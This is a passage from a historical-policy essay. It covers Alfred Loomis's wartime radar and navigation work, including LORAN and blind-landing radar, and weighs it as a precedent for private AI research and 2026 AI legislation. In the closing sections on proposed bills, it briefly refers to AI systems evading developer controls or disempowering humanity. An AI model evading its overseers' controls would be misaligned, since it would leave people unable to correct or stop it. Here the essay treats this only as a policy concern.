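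Small timing errors matter more as the curves spread apart. On the line between the stations, an error of one microsecond moves the curve by 150 metres, because a step towards one station is also a step away from the other. For a ship 800 kilometres out to sea from the midpoint between stations 400 kilometres apart, the same error moves the curve by about 600 metres. In practice there were other errors. Baxter puts LORAN's accuracy at about one per cent of the distance from the stations, and its range at 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) by day and twice that at night. The ship or aircraft sent out no signal, so an enemy could not use the system to find it.

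The hardest part was keeping stations hundreds of miles apart synchronized to within a microsecond. Loomis proposed a quartz clock at each station, with one station acting as master. Operators at the others watched for the master's pulses and adjusted their own clocks whenever the timing drifted. Alvarez traces this idea to the Shortt clocks at Tuxedo Park, in which an almost undisturbed pendulum corrected an ordinary clock. If he is right, the private laboratory's clearest scientific contribution to the war came from Loomis's research on time rather than his work on radar.

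Britain already had a navigation system called Gee that worked on the same principle as LORAN. Chance says that Loomis announced LORAN within a week of hearing about Gee from the British visitors. Others think Loomis reached the idea independently, since the visitors knew little about Gee. Chance is unreliable on the dates of that autumn, so his "week" is not strong evidence of copying. Either way, the British had the idea first and were already developing it, so Loomis did not introduce it to the Allies.

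LORAN's advantage over Gee was its range, and much of that came from the work of people other than Loomis. The laboratory's navigation group, which had only 73 people and was led by Melville Eastham, first planned to use a frequency of 30 megahertz and waves that travelled along the ground. In the summer of 1941 the group discovered that at lower frequencies, waves reflected from the upper atmosphere were steady enough for accurate timing at more than a thousand miles. By September it had changed to 2 megahertz. The first four stations, on the Atlantic coast of North America, began regular service on 1 October 1942. A later version, which also used the reflected waves to synchronise the stations, guided British bombers on about 22,000 sorties.

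### Ten radars that nobody wanted

Loomis's personal influence is easiest to see in ground-controlled approach, a way of landing aircraft in fog. Alvarez thought of it in the summer of 1941 while watching a prototype of the SCR-584 radar track an aircraft from the roof at MIT. He reasoned that if a radar could locate an aircraft precisely enough to shoot it down, a controller could use the same information to talk a pilot down to the runway.

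The first proper trials failed badly. When an aircraft came close to the ground, the radar would suddenly swing away from it and point at its reflection below the surface. Loomis invited Alvarez to dinner at his hotel in Boston and told him not to go home until they had a design that would work. That evening they settled on a different arrangement of antennas. In the final system, one radar tracked the traffic around the airfield, while two others swept thin, fan-shaped beams across the approach, one up and down to measure height and the other from side to side to measure direction. These two used three-centimetre waves, and their narrow beams kept reflections from the ground from confusing the controller.

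The US Army, the US Navy and the Royal Air Force had all said that their pilots would never take landing instructions from someone sitting comfortably on the ground. They preferred a cockpit instrument that let the pilot follow a radio beam. Loomis nevertheless used NDRC money to order ten sets of the ground-based system from a small West Coast radio company. He expected the services to change their minds once they saw it work, and he wanted sets ready for them.

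The radar landing system succeeded in tests at Washington's airport, where pilots who had never heard of it landed without being able to see out. The services rushed to order several hundred sets, and their senior officers then met at the Pentagon to divide up the first ten. Loomis and Alvarez listened in silence while the officers bargained over who would get each set. When all ten had been allotted, Loomis said quietly that there seemed to be a misunderstanding, since the sets belonged to the NDRC. The officers started again, and the NDRC kept one.

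Crews had made more than 2,000 blind landings with the system by the time the third production model appeared. Alvarez believed that without that dinner he would have dropped the idea and there would have been no effective blind-landing system during the war. As the inventor and Loomis's friend, he may have been biased, but his account is probably sound because he was also admitting that he had been ready to give up. The services also had some reason to prefer cockpit instruments, which Chance notes were later adopted by commercial airports.

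### The war without Tuxedo Park

In 1946 Ernest Lawrence told *Fortune* that he was perfectly sure radar would have been greatly delayed if Loomis had not existed, "at an enormous cost in American lives". Lawrence knew the work firsthand, but he was also one of Loomis's closest friends. His reasons were Loomis's courage in leading the committee, his tact, his help with patent disputes, and his use of his wealth to entertain the right people and make things easy. He did not mention the research at Tuxedo Park. Chance, who calls Loomis's effect on radar decisive, also stresses his influence over people and points out that the military already had pulsed radar when Loomis was working on his Doppler set.

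If Loomis had never built a radar at Tuxedo Park, the magnetron would still have reached the United States, because the British government developed it and Churchill decided to share it. The NDRC would probably still have taken up microwaves, since Baxter records that the armed services' first suggestions to it included research on very high frequencies and pulses. Edward Bowles's group at MIT would still have had its years of experience and its money from Sperry, but it would have lost a summer's practice with klystrons. The founders of the Radiation Laboratory would not have seen a demonstration of a set that Loomis then scrapped.

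Most of the physicists who met at MIT in November 1940 had never worked on radar, but they had a pulsed set running on the roof in less than eight weeks. They learned so quickly that a handful of colleagues' experience with a different kind of radar at Tuxedo Park cannot have saved them more than a few weeks. Without Loomis's private set, the Radiation Laboratory would probably still have opened that month.

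The Loomis Laboratory spent the thirteen years before 1939 on pure science, including ultrasonics, timekeeping and brain waves. None of this work was military, but it probably did more for American radar than the laboratory's radar set did, because it led physicists to trust Loomis. Without the laboratory, he would have been a retired banker with an interest in gadgets. He would not have met Lawrence at a conference in his own mansion, and Compton would have had no reason to put him in charge of a committee of radio engineers.

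Without Loomis as an organiser, the losses would have been larger, but the United States would still have had microwave radar. The British were pressing for a central laboratory, Bush and Compton could have created one, and Bell Laboratories had the magnetron running within weeks of its arrival. Another chairman might have let the companies take over the work, as several of them wanted. Bell would certainly have produced good sets, and it might have avoided the Radiation Laboratory's trouble in handing designs to industry. But a company with production contracts to fill would have had less reason to pursue 150 different systems. The objections to enlarging the laboratory in 1942 might also have succeeded without Loomis.

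Without Loomis's work, many American sets would probably have arrived some months later, and a few would never have been built. British ten-centimetre radar would have limited the damage in the Atlantic. The SCR-584 was in use at Anzio in early 1944, so a delay of three or four months would still have left some sets ready for the flying bombs, though fewer of them and with less experienced crews. Britain would have had Gee, and someone might have extended its range, but probably not by October 1942. Lawrence's "greatly" is therefore too strong for microwave radar as a whole.

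That assessment is about right for ground-controlled approach. All three services had rejected the idea and its inventor was ready to move on to other projects, but Loomis kept him working on it and ordered the sets.

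## Is Tuxedo Park a precedent for privately financed AI research?

Tuxedo Park is a weak precedent for privately financed AI research. Loomis took up ten-centimetre radar while the Army and Navy were neglecting it, and he later helped to run the public programme. But nothing came of his radar set, and the government was paying for the work within about a year and a half. One AI company has now raised more money in a single share offering than the OSRD spent in the whole war, and the government has not taken over the companies' work. AI also raises the question of whether Congress should restrict what private researchers may do, a question that hardly came up in 1940.

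### Loomis, Edison or the Manhattan Project?

Writers on AI rarely mention Loomis. Jain (2025), in *The Tower of Science*, draws a lesson for the present from Loomis's career, but it is about science funding, not AI. Jain argues that public money reaches the most pressing projects more efficiently when a scientist helps set budgets and priorities, and wants more people with technical training in government. The evidence comes mostly from the years when Loomis was spending public money, so it has little bearing on private research.

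Conant's biography prompted a few earlier comparisons that were not about AI. Chance wrote that a good biography of Loomis would be a primer on organising scientists in a national emergency. A reviewer in the Wilson Quarterly compared Loomis with Bill Gates, joking that Gates was wasting his time fighting the Justice Department when he could have been colonising Mars.

Private AI laboratories have more obvious precedents than Tuxedo Park. Eric Gilliam's advice to one such laboratory, Answer.AI, on the Good Science Project's website, draws on the earliest electrical research laboratories. Thomas Edison and General Electric ran theirs to produce things they could sell, as AI companies do, whereas Loomis ran his for the pleasure of research until 1939.

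In American politics, the usual comparison for AI research is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a similar state-led effort to win the technological competition with China, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said of the AI race, "This is Manhattan Project 2," the Nuclear Museum reported.

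Researchers have drawn a different lesson from the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds that a powerful new technology can briefly make ambitious controls politically possible. After 1945 the great powers seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race, but the effort failed because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

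*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison. It argues that armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet these industries stayed mostly private and the government became just another customer. This argument is persuasive for steel and electricity but less so for computing. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) points out that two government programmes, Apollo and the Minuteman missile, used more than 95 per cent of the chips made in 1965.

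Two works from 2026 turn instead to Vannevar Bush's plans for science after the war. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, a White House report modelled on Bush's 1945 report, Kratsios (2026) says American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend together. Kratsios concludes that the government should back individual scientists and new kinds of research organisation, and set national goals that industry can help meet.

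In *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics*, the mathematician Guillen (2026) argues that AI companies have built their wealth on publicly funded research and that the public should get more in return. The National Science Foundation supported early work on image processing and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, when private investors would not. Guillen suggests that the public might own part of any company that relies on such research, or collect a special tax or licensing fee from it. The paper uses Senator Kilgore's wartime proposal for public ownership of patents as a measure of how bold the reform should be.

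The essay is a polemic against the AI companies, and it does not explain how to measure a company's reliance on public research. But its examples are a useful corrective, because in them public money took the early risks and private investors followed, which is the reverse of the popular story about Loomis.

### The OSRD as a model for a crisis

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat have tried to learn from wartime research in much more detail. In *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), they described how the OSRD worked, and in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), they asked where its methods might work today. They discuss climate change and COVID-19 but not AI. A footnote lists Loomis's laboratory among the places where Americans experimented with radar before the war.

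Gross and Sampat think that people invoke the Manhattan Project too readily. It had one goal and one customer, whereas the OSRD ran dozens of programmes for several customers and changed its methods to suit the problem. The OSRD concentrated radar work at MIT because the parts of a radar set have to work together. Chemists could make and test each possible malaria drug separately, so the OSRD spread that work across many companies and universities, which tested more than 14,000 compounds. It supported two approaches to making penicillin at once. Companies learned to grow the drug from mould in huge quantities, but chemists did not manage to synthesise it during the war.

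Gross and Sampat draw advice from this for governments in a crisis, by which they mean an urgent problem that will get out of control unless someone contains it quickly. They say a government should choose research problems together with the people who will use the results, pay for rival approaches when speed matters and nobody knows which will work, and help with production as well as research. They think a new agency may do this faster than an old one. The American government concentrated on vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Gross and Sampat believe an agency like the OSRD could have coordinated work on treatments, tests and hospital practice too.

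They also see limits to the OSRD as a precedent. In 1940 the federal government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture, so the OSRD filled an obvious gap. The United States now has thousands of companies and nearly 300 universities that could do such work. The OSRD also developed most of its inventions for the armed forces, whereas private firms would have to adopt many of the technologies needed to address climate change.

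By these tests, the OSRD is a poor model for AI as a whole. Companies are already developing AI quickly and finding their own customers, and many people who want the government to step in want it to slow the work down. The model fits better where companies have little commercial reason to do research that the government needs. DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, describes one such case in *AI Forge* (2026). The agency sees a gap between commercial AI and what the armed forces require, and is inviting university teams to help close it.

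### A head start on the committee

The case for Tuxedo Park as a precedent rests on Loomis's ability to start research before the government asked for it, whether or not his radar set was any good. Lawmakers can vote only on what someone proposes, and in the spring of 1939 neither service was pressing for ten-centimetre radar. Loomis bought klystrons and put people to work without having to persuade a committee. When the government needed a chairman for its Microwave Committee a year later, he was one of the few people who knew the subject and did not work for a company that made the equipment.

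As chairman, Loomis influenced the laboratory's first programme and its later size, and he kept much of his independence. Jain quotes Bush's view that Loomis "had never taken an order from anybody at any time" before the war and seldom took one during it. A private project can therefore fail technically and still give its owner considerable influence over the public programme that replaces it.

This part of the case is sound, although Loomis was appointed partly because Compton and Bush had trusted him for years, not only because of his radar work. AT&T's radar work before its Navy contract is better evidence for the other part, that private money can develop a military technology beyond its early stages.

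Both parts apply to AI. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* notes that private industry is paying for the technology and employs most of the talent. A government that wanted to start its own AI programme, or to regulate those of others, would have to ask the companies for much of the information it needed.

### A British tube and a quick contract

The first objection to treating Tuxedo Park as a precedent is that Loomis scrapped his own radar set in favour of a British invention, the magnetron. Gross and Sampat write that the Tizard Mission and the magnetron it brought "jump-started" the American programme.

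The government could also fund research quickly. The NDRC could review a proposal within a week and send a letter of intent, so work could begin during contract negotiations. According to Gross and Sampat, the Radiation Laboratory started research several months before MIT and the government agreed on the final contract. This suggests that Loomis owed his head start at least as much to his interest in a neglected subject as to any slowness in the government.

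These facts refute the claim that private research decided the war. They weaken the claim about influence less, because Loomis remained chairman long after his set had been scrapped. Luck also played some part. Without the British tube, the committee would have spent the autumn of 1940 looking for a powerful source of microwaves, and the companies that might have supplied one would have been in a stronger bargaining position.

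### From the golf course to the stock market

The table compares Loomis's radar project with the leading American AI companies.

| | Loomis, 1939–40 | AI companies, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of spending | Perhaps $25,000 for the set, apart from wages | About $81 billion from one company's share offering |
| Source of money | One man's fortune | Investors and paying customers |
| Secrecy | Few people knew of the project | Products are public, but many methods are secret |
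| Government as customer | The only likely buyer in wartime | One customer among many |
| Absorbed by the state | Staff moved to a federally funded laboratory | Companies still private in December 2026 |

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised the $81 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. By Gross and Sampat's figures, the OSRD spent $536 million on research and development, or a little over $9 billion in 2022 money. The share offering raised roughly eight or nine times as much as the OSRD spent on all its research, including radar, rockets and penicillin. At the same conversion rate, the Radiation Laboratory cost about $1.7 billion over five years, and a $25,000 radar set would cost about $420,000.

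The government could easily outspend Loomis in 1940, but it could not take over AI so cheaply today. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) estimates that American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024. The cash in Roosevelt's emergency fund of June 1940 would be worth about $1.1 billion by the same conversion.

The source of a project's money affects how easily it can be stopped. Loomis could scrap his radar without answering to shareholders. Investors in an AI company expect a return, so its managers have a strong reason to keep developing and selling new models. But a company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, which Loomis did not do.

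Secrecy is harder to compare. Guillen complains that AI companies announce results from internal models that outsiders cannot fully examine, and that they make scientists sign confidentiality agreements before sharing findings. If a company reports ten problems its system solved but not the thousands it failed to solve, readers cannot tell how capable the system is. The objection is fair, but people can at least use the models the companies sell. Congress was also better informed in 2026 than in 1940, because members knew that powerful AI existed and had heard its makers warn about it.

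The armed forces could stop a poor radar by refusing to buy it. If the Defense Department refused to buy a commercial AI model, the company could still sell it to everyone else. Computer chips were an intermediate case, because the government bought nearly all of them in the mid-1960s but other buyers later dominated the market.

Through MIT, the government took on most of what was useful at Tuxedo Park. According to Jain, the test benches, oscilloscope racks and radar van from Loomis's workshop went to Cambridge, where some of his people were already going. Nothing similar has happened to the AI companies. NSF says AI Forge will link them with universities and the intelligence agencies through a forum run by a nonprofit. That arrangement leaves the companies in private hands.

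The state could still take more control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government project that takes over so much computing power that nobody else can train the most advanced models, which would have much the same effect as nationalising the companies. The move to public control was easier in 1940 because Loomis wanted to join the public programme and had no business to lose.

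### Voting money and making rules

In June 1940 Congress was deciding how to spend public money, while the argument over AI in 2026 is mostly about what companies may do with their own. The difference matters most when Congress does nothing. A public project then cannot begin, or it runs short of money, as the Radiation Laboratory nearly did in July 1941, but a private project can carry on.

If Congress had refused Roosevelt his emergency fund, the Radiation Laboratory might not have opened that autumn, but Loomis could still have tested radar from his truck on the golf course. Delay in Congress was a problem for Bush because he needed public money, whereas with AI it mainly hinders people who want to restrain the companies.

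Rules also have to be more precise than funding. Congress could vote Roosevelt an emergency fund without knowing how he would use it, but a law that forbids a kind of AI must define that kind, because somebody may go to prison for building it.

The government can also influence private conduct by attaching conditions to its funding. MIT accepted the NDRC's patent terms along with its contract. But such conditions bind only those who take the money, and a company that can raise billions from investors can turn a contract down.

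Congress has regulated private research before. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for letting government agencies classify sensitive AI research, even when private researchers do it. The precedent is imperfect because the government had already built the bomb and controlled most of the work by 1946, so the act disturbed few private businesses. An AI law would affect companies that already have investors and customers.

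A president can sometimes make rules without a new law, but the next president can undo them. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies training large models to share the results of safety tests with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the most advanced AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

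### What Congress had decided by December 2026

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law to control development of the most advanced AI systems. It funded AI research through agencies such as DARPA and NSF but left private companies largely alone. Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, a September Associated Press report, that Congress had done little to restrain the industry even though some of the industry's own leaders were warning of catastrophe.

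Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest of the bills described here. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says it would ban any AI system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The definition is broad enough that lawyers could argue over whether the strongest existing models already meet it. Cappelletti reported that some AI companies' employees supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

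Anthropic had been privately circulating a much milder draft, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results.

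Both proposals cover the danger that an AI system might act against the people responsible for it, a danger Loomis's radar never posed. Anthropic's draft covers it in the clause about evading controls. Sanders and Casar's ban extends to systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Whether he is right depends partly on how courts would read the draft alongside the government's existing powers. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked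 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it had been openly advocating these policies since June, but agreed to rewrite part of the bill after the criticism.

Anthropic's draft resembles Loomis's chairmanship more closely than anything in the company's laboratories does. In both cases, people who had worked privately on a technology helped shape the government's response to it. But Loomis advised on how to spend public money and answered to Compton and Bush, whereas Anthropic proposed the conditions under which the government could stop Anthropic itself. That gives lawmakers more reason to seek advice elsewhere.

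Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
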